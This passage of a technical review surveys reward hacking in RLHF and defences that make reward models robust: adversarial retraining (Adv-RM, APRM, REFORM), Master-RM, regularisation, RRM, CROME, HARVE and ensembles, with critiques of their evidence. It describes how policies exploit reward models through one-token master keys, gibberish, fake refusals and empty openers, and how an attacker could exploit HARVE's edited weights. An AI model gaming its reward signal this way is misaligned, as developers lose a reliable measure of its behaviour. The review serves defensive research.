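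*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.37 between three benchmarks and the results of reinforcement learning. All its correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it compared six models. With so few models, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

### Best-of-N and data filtering

Rare faults in a reward model are much less of a risk with best-of-N selection than with training. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the starting policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, or 1.8 nats for 16 samples. Lyu and colleagues found that about 1 in 9,200 answers was worthless before training. At that rate, about 1 prompt in 575 would have a worthless answer among its 16 samples, whereas the policy that Zhao and colleagues trained gave such answers almost every time.

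Reinforcement learning is riskier than best-of-N mainly because it can continue optimising much further, but it isn't riskier at every level of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N both improves and over-optimises at a smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning does, and that the relationship between the reward model's score and the gold score was similar for both methods.

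Filtering a dataset once is also fairly safe, because it only selects from existing text. A fault in the reward model lets bad text through only as often as that text appears in the pool, unless someone wrote it to exploit the filter. The risk grows if a developer trains on the selected text, generates new text and filters again.

Suppose 1 response in 10,000 contains a fault that the reward model scores above everything else. The developer keeps the best of 16 responses to each prompt and trains the model to reproduce what it kept. If $p$ is the share of faulty responses before a round, the share afterwards is $1-(1-p)^{16}$:

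| Rounds of selection and training | Share of faulty responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

Real training wouldn't reproduce the selected responses exactly, and few faults would win every comparison. The calculation still shows that a safe method can become dangerous after a few repetitions and that a check after the first round could easily miss the problem.

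### What to monitor and when to stop

A rising reward doesn't show that the policy is improving, because the reward also rises when the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. Amazon's team also tracked the reward on prompts from outside the training set, but scored the responses with the same Skywork model. This test can show that the policy's behaviour carries over to new prompts, but it can't reveal a fault in the reward model.

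Response length, KL divergence and the number of distinct outputs are very easy to track, and tracking them would have exposed both policies that learned to write only an opener. It is also worth investigating when reward rises slowly for a long time and then suddenly speeds up, because this happened when the refusals became common.

Tasks with known answers provide a stronger check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000, while the training score still looked healthy at about 0.50. The training score collapsed around step 1,302, so the drop in held-out accuracy was visible about 300 steps earlier. The developers first blamed truncated responses and doubled the length limit, but the collapse returned because the problem was in the reward.

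For open-ended tasks, developers can use other judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. A trick that fools the training judge would have to fool three models from different companies to go undetected. But the panel uses the same list of criteria as the training judge, so it can't detect a fault in the list.

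Testing on one benchmark with one judge gives weaker protection against reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some policies that had clearly hacked their reward scored only slightly lower on Arena-Hard. Its authors suspect that the benchmark's judge rewarded the same tricks.

It also helps to read some of the responses. The fake refusals fooled two strong judges but are obvious to a person, and the researchers found them consistently in the 100 outputs they inspected. Even if a trick appears in only 10% of responses, someone who reads 30 at random has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

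No fixed number of training steps is safe. Quality peaked at step 50 in one of the experiments above and around step 240 in another, and the same 2026 study of rubric-based training found that the onset of hacking varied substantially between runs. A developer can save checkpoints regularly, train until the independent measures have clearly fallen, and then return to the checkpoint that scored best on them. This optimises slightly against those measures, but choosing among a few dozen checkpoints applies far less optimisation than thousands of training updates.

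Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial run of reinforcement learning before anyone relies on a reward model. The trial can take little compute, since in their experiments a 1.5B policy exposed the fault in Qwen's process reward model within 100 steps. A trial in which a small policy finds no fault would be less informative, because a larger policy or a longer run might find one.

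## Defences that train on adversarial examples

When someone finds text that a reward model overrates, the obvious repair is to label that text as bad and train the model again. Adversarial training does this systematically. Its ideal goal is a reward model that does well in the worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)}\Big[\max_{\tilde y \in S(x)} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)\Big]$$

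Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, $y_w$ is a good response and $S(x)$ is a set of bad ones. The inner maximum picks the bad response that the current model overrates most. No search can find that response among all possible texts, so in practice training covers only the responses that a particular attack finds.

### What a defence has to show

A convincing defence should withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed or rerun against the defended model by someone who knows about the defence. The defended model should also stay accurate on ordinary answers, since a reward model that gave every text the same score would be impossible to exploit but useless. Finally, a policy trained against the defended model should perform better, or at least keep improving for longer, because accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well the policy will perform.

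Work on image classifiers shows why the attack has to be adaptive. Some early defences added a step, such as rounding the pixel values, that left gradient attacks without a useful gradient. The adversarial images still existed, and attackers found them by approximating the gradient or by using only the classifier's outputs. Other defences trained classifiers on images altered by a single-step attack. These classifiers could resist that attack but still fail against one that took many smaller steps.

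Defences for text have had similar problems, as better attacks broke both SecAlign and the text-matching model trained to withstand typos. Tamber and colleagues point out that an earlier study trained chatbots on GCG's output without checking whether the chatbots also resisted swaps not derived from the gradient.

### Retraining with Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM, their attack based on disagreement between two reward models, to produce training data. In each new pair, the rejected response is a successful attack. The preferred response is an ordinary answer from the starting model that the attacked reward model scored above average for that prompt. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they attacked the new model, added the resulting examples to the data and trained again.

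No person labels these pairs, so the method depends on the attack correctly identifying the worse response. Human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of Adv-RM's attacks on the three released models. If the rate is similar elsewhere, up to about a fifth of the new pairs could have a wrong or arbitrary label.

The researchers stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. In each round they trained a new attacker against the new reward model, which is a much harder test than replaying old attacks. But they retrained until this attack failed, so its failure is partly a result of when they chose to stop. The attack also works only when the two reward models disagree. If the second model learned from the same added pairs, the two would disagree less often, and the attack could fail even though bad responses with high scores still existed.

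Accuracy on ordinary answers held up. These are the scores on RewardBench:

| Section | Conventional training | After Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Harder chat | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Safety | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| Reasoning | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Average | 83.3 | 84.0 |

A gain of 0.7 points on RewardBench is reasonable evidence that the retraining did no harm. It is too small to count as an improvement, particularly as Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoints to keep.

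The effect on policies was larger. With the retrained reward model, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in conventional RLHF. But in the synthetic experiment, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one from conventional training. A developer who already stops training at the right time would therefore gain little, and the main benefit is that stopping late does less damage. Two language models and a 70B reward model judged the policies on 128 prompts, so the evaluation would have missed any exploit that worked on all three.

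Conventional RLHF takes 224 A100 hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds the same amount, 192 hours to train an attacker and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. A third round brought little further benefit.

In the synthetic experiment, policies did best with about 1,000 adversarial pairs per round and got worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples are too alike, so a large number of them makes the reward model overfit to one kind of fault. If so, a mixture of attacks might allow a larger training set.

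### Would a different attack still work?

Bukharin and colleagues retrained 8-billion-parameter models that they had built themselves, so their results don't show that the method would repair the released 27B, 70B and 340B models they attacked. The results also don't show how a retrained model would perform against an unrelated attack. Tamber and colleagues note that Bukharin and colleagues didn't test their models against standard attacks, such as gradient-guided swaps. Zhang and colleagues ran TOMPA, an attack that produces gibberish by renumbering a policy's tokens, on two ordinary Skywork models. They left training on its output to future work.

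There is some reason to expect TOMPA to succeed, since it found gibberish that scored highly on Skywork models, even though those models already gave most gibberish low scores. Training on a thousand more examples of bad text, most of them far closer to normal writing, probably wouldn't remove all these exceptions.

Training on TOMPA's own output would have a clear advantage because nobody could dispute the labels. But a repaired model might have other faults of the same kind, and each search for them needs a new reinforcement learning run. This training might also do little for ordinary RLHF, where policies have tended to exploit faults using readable text.

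### Training against several attacks at once

Tamber and colleagues (February 2026) mainly studied transfer between attacks. They trained reward models on two public preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and an earlier Skywork collection, and added one or more kinds of adversarial training.

Three of these use altered copies of each response. The alteration can be a crude edit such as a typo, a gradient-guided token swap or the insertion of an unrelated sentence. None of them should make a response better, so the training adds a penalty whenever the altered copy $\tilde y$ outscores the original $y$:

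$$w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a typo raises a score from 2 to 5, the penalty is $9w$, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty. The rule doesn't require a gold judge, but it will occasionally be wrong when a random edit fixes a mistake.

A fourth kind, projected gradient descent (PGD), shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the ordinary training loss, without changing the text. The model then trains on both the original and the shifted version. A fifth trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores. It added little robustness, so the researchers left it out when they combined the other four.

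Reward models trained against a single kind of attack often remained weak against others. Combining several kinds of attack in training made them more robust, in some cases more than training against the tested attack alone, and also improved their accuracy on ordinary text. Policies trained with these reward models showed less reward hacking and were better aligned.

This is a better test than Adv-RM's in two ways. The researchers ran each attack from scratch on the defended models and allowed up to 512 steps, although the training had used only single-step alterations. They also included an attack that the training had not imitated, the context-based word swaps that had worked best on undefended Skywork models.

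However, all of these attacks edit or add to an existing response, whereas TOMPA and Adv-RM generate whole responses. A reward model could learn to ignore swapped words and inserted sentences but still overrate a response that merely repeats the prompt.

### REFORM: letting the reward model guide the search

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, a method that finds a reward model's failures by steering a language model as it generates text. This takes less compute than training an attacker by reinforcement learning.

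To find good answers that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a language model that writes good answers. At each position it takes the five most likely next tokens and chooses the one that minimises

$$r(x,\,y_{<i}\,v)\;-\;\alpha \log \pi(v \mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ is the candidate token and $\pi$ is the language model. The first term favours tokens that lower the reward, and the second keeps the text fluent. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour unlikely tokens, the opposite of its stated aim.)

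Suppose one candidate has a reward of 2 and a probability of 60%, while another has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5%. The search picks the candidate with the lower total. With $\alpha$ at 1, the totals are 2.5 and 4.0, so it picks the first. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, they are 2.05 and 1.3, so it picks the second.

REFORM looks for bad answers that the reward model overrates by using a language model trained on reversed preferences and choosing tokens that raise the reward. The reward model has to score unfinished text, which it wasn't trained to do, but this avoids completing the response for every candidate token.

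In one published failure, the prompt asked for help with a cyberattack on a bank. The reward model gave a score of 2.08 to an answer that described methods and −1.21 to a refusal with capital letters scattered through its words, although the refusal was plainly better.

Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found especially influential. They paired each failure with the original response it should have beaten or lost to, then retrained from scratch. They describe this as 5% more data, but their table shows the Anthropic dataset growing by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Adding two variants for each selected pair, one good and one bad, would account for the difference.

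The retrained models kept most of their ordinary accuracy, which went from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be due to chance.

The robustness test edited responses with padding, repetition, misspellings and capital letters. On average the edits did less damage to the REFORM models than to ordinary ones, although the result for capital letters was slightly worse. But according to the paper's formula, the edits apply only to the preferred response, so the test measures how often a good answer stops outscoring a worse one after it is made messier. An attacker exploits the opposite error, in which a bad answer scores too high.

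REFORM is also weaker at finding bad answers that the reward model overrates. It found these about as well as simpler methods that don't use the reward model, and its advantage was in finding underrated good answers. Considering ten or more tokens at each position turned up more overrated answers but made the text less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five to exclude meaningless responses from the training data. That limit is sensible for a safety classifier, but it rules out most of the gibberish that other attacks exploit.

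With best-of-16 selection and two kinds of preference training, the REFORM reward model led policies to give slightly less harmful answers with about the same variety. However, the researchers stopped the reinforcement learning run early, so it doesn't show whether REFORM delays over-optimisation.

Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their models are robust in general. They write that no search through text could generate every failure, and that a guarantee of robustness would probably have to come from the network's internal representations. Their robustness tests all use fixed edits, and a new guided search against the retrained model would have been a harder test.

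In their experiments, fine-tuning an existing reward model on the new examples alone reduced its accuracy on BeaverTails from 68.8% to 51.5%, which is close to guessing. Adding a loss term to keep the model's internal state close to the original brought accuracy only to 52.3%. Mixing in the original training data avoids this problem, but people who want to patch a downloaded reward model may not have that data.

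### Master-RM: learning to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues found a simple repair for generative reward models that accept a colon as a correct solution. They took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one begins "To solve the problem, we need to find the sets A and B". They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set to produce Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B.

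The table gives false positive rates for the ten master keys described earlier, across five datasets. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human labels on 500 responses, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Added training | Average | Worst key and dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
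| Master-RM-7B | The same, plus 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B | The same, on a larger model | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

The first three judges share a base model, so comparing them separates the effects of the two kinds of training data. Most of the fall in the average came with the ordinary examples, though Multi-sub RM also uses a different prompt. Adding the first sentences to the training data then removed most of what was left.

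Qwen2.5-72B labelled the ordinary examples, although it accepted the master keys 67% of the time. Multi-sub RM did not inherit this fault from the labels, presumably because most of the examples were real attempts at an answer. A flawed judge can evidently provide good training labels if the data rarely triggers its flaw.

Neither Master-RM lost accuracy on real answers. The 7B model scored 94.5% on VerifyBench and 84.4% on the harder version, compared with 95.0% and 82.5% for Multi-sub RM. A judge that had only learned to say YES less often would probably have scored lower.

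The repair extends beyond its training examples. Zhao and colleagues checked that none of the ten keys appeared among the added sentences, which were English and mostly specific to a question. Master-RM-7B still rejected almost every blank, punctuation mark and foreign word for "solution". It seems to have learned the general rule that a response without an answer is wrong, rather than a list of forbidden phrases.

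There is much less evidence for other kinds of answers. The researchers tested their new keys only on GPT-4o. They suggest that phrases from the end of a solution, such as those announcing a check of the work, may need separate study. A response could also contain a full but wrong solution, or two different final answers so that one matches the reference. The added examples are all short and unfinished, so they give the judge little training on either kind of response.

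"One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge" does not report a policy trained against Master-RM. Repeating the paper's collapsed training run with Master-RM as the judge would be an informative adaptive test. A policy that could no longer earn reward with "Thought Process:" might learn to solve the problems, or it might find the next-easiest output that the judge accepts.

### A game between a generator and a process reward model

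Adv-RM alternates between long attacks and complete retraining. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained the attacker and the reward model together in a method they call APRM. A generator receives a correct step from a mathematical solution and rewrites it. The process reward model then decides whether the new step is correct, and a program determines who was right:

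| Rewritten step | Reward model's verdict | Generator earns | Reward model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still right | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still right | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the reward model both start as Llama-3.1-8B and train in turns, each getting five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the steps the reward model trains on are correct ones from the dataset, and the other half are wrong ones from current and past generators. Including past generators prevents the reward model from forgetting old tricks as it learns to detect new ones.

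The generator's errors became harder to spot. One problem concerns a die whose faces change after the first roll in a way that depends on whether the result is odd or even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out the chance of rolling a 2 correctly for each case, 1/3 and 1/6, and then averaged them to get 1/4. The first case has a probability of only 1/3, so the right answer is

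$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac29$$

The paper also offers a proof that the game converges to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The proof has a gap. Juneja and colleagues add a penalty that gives each player a single best reply to the other's strategy, then infer that the two players' updates converge together. This inference works in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the game above the payoffs don't cancel, so the penalty would have to be strong compared with the players' effect on each other, but its weight in the experiments was only 0.01. The researchers say in a footnote that they don't claim to reach the equilibrium in practice.

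The experiments are more persuasive. They used the reward model to guide four language models through mathematics problems, sampling up to five versions of each step. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier process reward model tested. However, some of its averages don't match the individual scores, and a plain average of those scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

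They also trained Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning with different rewards. These are its accuracies afterwards:

| Reward during training | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| With ReST-MCTS | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% | 61.4% | 23.3% |
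| With APRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% | 65.7% | 25.3% |

This is the strongest policy result for any of these defences, because the problems have known answers and scoring them didn't rely on a judge that could be fooled. However, the policy also earned reward for a correct final answer, so the result doesn't test the reward model on its own. That extra reward would have discouraged the empty opening sentence that scored perfectly on Qwen's process reward model.

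The reward formula may also be exploitable because it adds up the reward model's probabilities over all the steps, so ten steps at 0.6 earn 6 points while four steps at 0.95 earn 3.8. A policy could pad its solutions to earn more, and a bonus for the right answer wouldn't stop it from padding correct ones. The accuracy figures can't show whether the policy did this.

Juneja and colleagues compared APRM with a version of Adv-RM that they adapted to process reward models. The adapted Adv-RM did worse on every benchmark, scoring 61.0% against APRM's 90.7% on OlympiadBench with Gemma-3-27B. This is weak evidence against the original Adv-RM, which was designed for complete responses and different data. But it fits the idea that disagreement between two models exposes strange text better than it exposes subtle mistakes in reasoning.

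APRM has the opposite limitation. Its checking program accepts a rewritten step only if it is between half and twice as long as the original and uses similar wording. This keeps the errors subtle, but it also prevents the generator from submitting a blank, a repeated question or an opening sentence with no mathematics. The program may also mark a valid step as wrong because it takes a different route from the reference. The generator would then earn a point for a correct step, and the reward model would lose one for accepting it.

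APRM takes about 72 GPU hours to train, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS, a far smaller increase than Adv-RM's. The paper doesn't report an attack on the finished reward model, and its examples include errors that the generator never learned to produce. In one, a solver applied a convergence test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate, and the reward model accepted the step. Training a policy on APRM's score alone, with no reward for the final answer, would show whether such gaps are easy to exploit.

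## Defences that change the objective, the scoring head or the training loop

Adversarial training relies on a search for its examples, so it can miss faults that the search doesn't find. Other defences don't use a search. Some change the reward model's loss or add training pairs that follow a simple rule. One edits the vector that turns the network's internal state into a score. Others combine several reward models or add a detector that adjusts the reward during policy training. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from fixed edits, best-of-N selection and ordinary policy training, which are much weaker tests than an adaptive attack.

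### Similar scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, also trained a reward model to withstand its edits. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each response in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, and trained the model to minimise

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $s$ is the rating, $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ is 10. Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, and the model scores the original 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.0. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 6.4, so training mainly pulls the two scores together.

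The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after the edits:

| Section | Standard model | Regularised model | Drop, standard | Drop, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 | 15.8 |

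The drop on harder chat roughly halved, but more than half of that change came from the regularised model scoring 4.2 points lower on unedited pairs. It gained only 3.6 points on edited ones. On safety it scored lower on both, so the smaller drop there is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues think the safety scores fell because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. The chat and reasoning results are better evidence that regularisation helps, since accuracy on edited text rose by 4.3 and 3.2 points.

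Training on paraphrases also helped with quite different edits. On harder chat, the average drop from the other edits fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, but the drop from paraphrasing itself barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4. The two responses in these pairs often differ only subtly, so a paraphrase may sometimes change which one is better.

In best-of-64 selection, a Llama-3-70B judge preferred the regularised model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of cases. Best-of-64 is fairly mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats. Wu and colleagues did not attack the regularised model with a search, and they expect learned attacks to do more damage than their fixed edits. This kind of training added little robustness in the searches that Tamber and colleagues ran.

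### Keeping scores centred on zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace over-optimisation to the length of the network's internal vectors. If $h$ is the final internal state and $w$ holds the weights of the last layer, the score is

$$r(x,y)=w^\top h=\|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gap between two responses grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. Once a pair is in the right order, the network can therefore reduce the loss just by making $h$ longer. Hong and colleagues found that this training spreads the lengths of $h$ too widely, and they call the spread the main source of over-optimisation.

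A long $h$ can score high even when it points only slightly in the direction of $w$. If $w$ has length 1, an $h$ of length 10 whose cosine with $w$ is 0.3 scores 3, while an $h$ of length 100 with a cosine of 0.1 scores 10.

Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises a reward model when its scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. Scores of 2, −2, 1 and −1 incur no penalty. If the first rises to 30, the sum becomes 28 and the penalty pushes that outlier down strongly. The penalty also fixes the general level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary. However, it doesn't directly limit each score, because 30 and −30 in the same batch would cancel.

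Hong and colleagues report that reward models trained this way were more accurate on unseen inputs in four settings, and that the resulting policies agreed better with a gold preference model. With an 8B reward model, the policy also had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, and gave answers that were 40% shorter.

Testing on unseen inputs measures generalisation, which is easier than resisting text chosen to exploit the model. TOMPA's gibberish would be a good test because its extreme scores are the kind of outlier the penalty is meant to prevent. But the penalty applies only to training text, so it could affect gibberish only indirectly.

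### Answers borrowed from other prompts

If 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to break such shortcuts by adding training pairs that include answers to other prompts. In these pairs, an answer to the current prompt beats an answer to another prompt, even one that is longer and better formatted, and two answers to other prompts tie.

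For each prompt, they combined its two responses with four from two other examples. Six responses form 15 pairs, of which one is the original, eight match a relevant response with an irrelevant one, and six match two irrelevant responses and count as ties. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so the ordinary model was off by at least that much on about a third of the pairs it saw. Many of these were probably ties, because the model had not been trained to predict 50%.

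The paper offers a proof that the new pairs remove the influence of features such as length. The proof doesn't account for a simple rule that fits all the data: choose the on-topic answer if there is only one, and the longer answer if both are on topic. This rule gets every new pair with a relevant answer right, can predict a tie for the rest, and still relies on length for the original pairs.

In practice the method did reduce the preference for length. Liu and colleagues used the ordinary and the robust model to select or train policies based on Gemma-2-9B, then compared the policies' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2.0:

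| Policy | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 50.1% → 53.2% | 36.9% → 47.7% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 57.6% → 63.0% | 40.5% → 62.8% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 41.1% → 43.3% | 33.5% → 52.5% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

DPO trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Its adjusted win rate rose by 19 points but its raw win rate by only 2, so most of the gain came from giving similar answers in fewer words. The best-of-64 result is stronger, because the raw win rate rose by 5 points while answers became 41% shorter.

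On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Harder chat improved from 51.5% to 65.6%, but reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

The test closest to an attack used a planted shortcut. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses, retrained both models, and then put the phrase before some of the candidates in best-of-N selection. The robust model chose responses with the phrase less often than the other model did. The method can therefore weaken a shortcut that nobody listed in advance, although the researchers planted this one rather than finding it by search.

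Bukharin and colleagues tested RRM in full RLHF and found it a strong baseline, but policies trained with Adv-RM's reward model were much more stable. The 0% attack success rate their paper lists for RRM measures how often an answer to another prompt works as an attack, not how well a model trained with RRM resists attacks.

RRM should help against text that earns a high score regardless of the question. It is less likely to stop Skywork from rewarding responses that repeat the prompt, since a repeated prompt is on topic.

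### Rewrites that change one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the effect of irrelevant features and the later CROME as strengthening that of relevant ones. For CROME, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy. Gemini then rewrote the answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version.

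A rewrite rarely changes only one thing, since a more complete answer is usually longer too. CROME therefore also shows the reward model pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. If the scores of two such answers differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This term is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3. The paper's full loss has an extra minus sign before this term, which would push the scores apart. The tie pairs have the same weakness as RRM's, because a model could ignore length for unrelated questions and still reward it for relevant ones.

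The researchers trained Bradley-Terry models on Gemma-2-9B with each method and tested them on RewardBench:

| Section | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Harder chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of CROME's advantage over RRM is in safety. RRM improved reasoning here, so the drop in reasoning reported in the RRM paper may have depended on the training data or the type of model.

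Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, which was not yet public, and found CROME more accurate than the other models on 21 of 23 edits. In a version that used the open model Gemma-3-27B instead of Gemini, CROME's average accuracy fell from 85.2% on RewardBench to 67.9% on the edited text, while RRM's fell from 82.5% to 64.7%. The drops are 17.3 and 17.9 points, so CROME did better on edited text mainly because it was more accurate to begin with.

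In best-of-32 selection, a GPT-4 judge preferred the response selected by CROME in 45% of cases and the one selected by RRM in 22%, with ties in the rest. The main experiments include neither reinforcement learning nor a search for adversarial responses.

### Removing a direction from the scoring vector

HARVE changes only the scoring vector $w$. Liu and colleagues, who built RewardHackBench, start with pairs in which the reward model scores the faulty response above the good one. For each kind of fault, they average the difference between the model's internal states for the two responses. This gives a direction that the model mistakenly rewards, and HARVE subtracts the component of $w$ along it.

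Suppose the internal state has two dimensions, roughly substance and polish, and $w=(3,2)$. A good answer at $(4,1)$ scores 14, while a polished but faulty one at $(3,4)$ scores 17. The difference between them is $d=(-1,3)$. The part of $w$ along $d$ is

$$\frac{w\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d=\frac{3}{10}(-1,3)=(-0.3,\,0.9)$$

Subtracting it removes the direction completely and gives $w=(3.3,1.1)$, so both answers now score 14.3. To make the good answer score higher, HARVE multiplies the subtracted part by a strength $\alpha$ above 1. With $\alpha=1.25$, the good answer scores 14.4 and the faulty one 13.6.

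When there are several kinds of fault, HARVE replaces $w$ with $w-\alpha Pw$, where $P$ is the projection onto the space spanned by the directions of all the faults.

For each of eight models, the researchers targeted the three or four kinds of legal fault it handled worst. The training split has only about 20 pairs for each kind, and HARVE uses only those the model gets wrong, so some directions may be based on ten examples or fewer. On held-out pairs of the targeted kinds, the models' average accuracy rose from 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data reached about 70% in its better version.

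The paper's text gives an average gain of 21.1 points, but its table gives 24.0. According to the text, accuracy on the other kinds of fault also improved for all eight models, but the table shows it falling for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Results on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, mostly improved, but the researchers took RM-Bench into account when choosing $\alpha$, so it isn't an independent check.

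They also split each direction into a part related to general style and a remainder. Removing the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted faults by 0.8 points, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the parts interact. A simpler explanation is that a ranking changes only when the faulty answer loses its entire lead. If style and the remainder each contribute 1.5 to a score lead of 3, removing either one leaves the faulty answer ahead.

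### What an attacker could do with the edited weights

HARVE leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so an attacker could run the same searches on the edited model. In an 8B Llama model, the internal state has 4,096 dimensions and HARVE edits at most four directions. Gibberish that scores highly because of the other directions would keep nearly all of its score.

The edit may also create a new fault. Along any direction $v$ that it removes, the model's new sensitivity is

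$$(w-\alpha Pw)\cdot v=(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot v$$

All eight models use an $\alpha$ above 1, from 1.1 to 2.5, so the sensitivity changes sign. A model that used to reward missing caveats would now reward extra ones. RM-Mistral-7B uses 2.5, which makes the reversed preference one and a half times as strong as the original. An attacker could compare the edited vector with the original public one to see what the developer had changed, then write text that exploits the reversed preference.

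This is a prediction from the formula, but it would be easy to test. Someone could add needless caveats to the good answers in RewardHackBench, check whether their scores rise, and then run TOMPA or gradient-guided swaps on the edited model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested an edited reward model in RLHF.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, which usually differ in their random seeds or training data. The developer can train the policy on the average score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree:

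$$R(x,y)=\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_K)-\lambda\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_K)$$

Suppose two models score one response 6 and 2, and another 3.5 and 3.5. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so the first response wins. With $\lambda=1$, the first response's score falls to 2, so the second wins.

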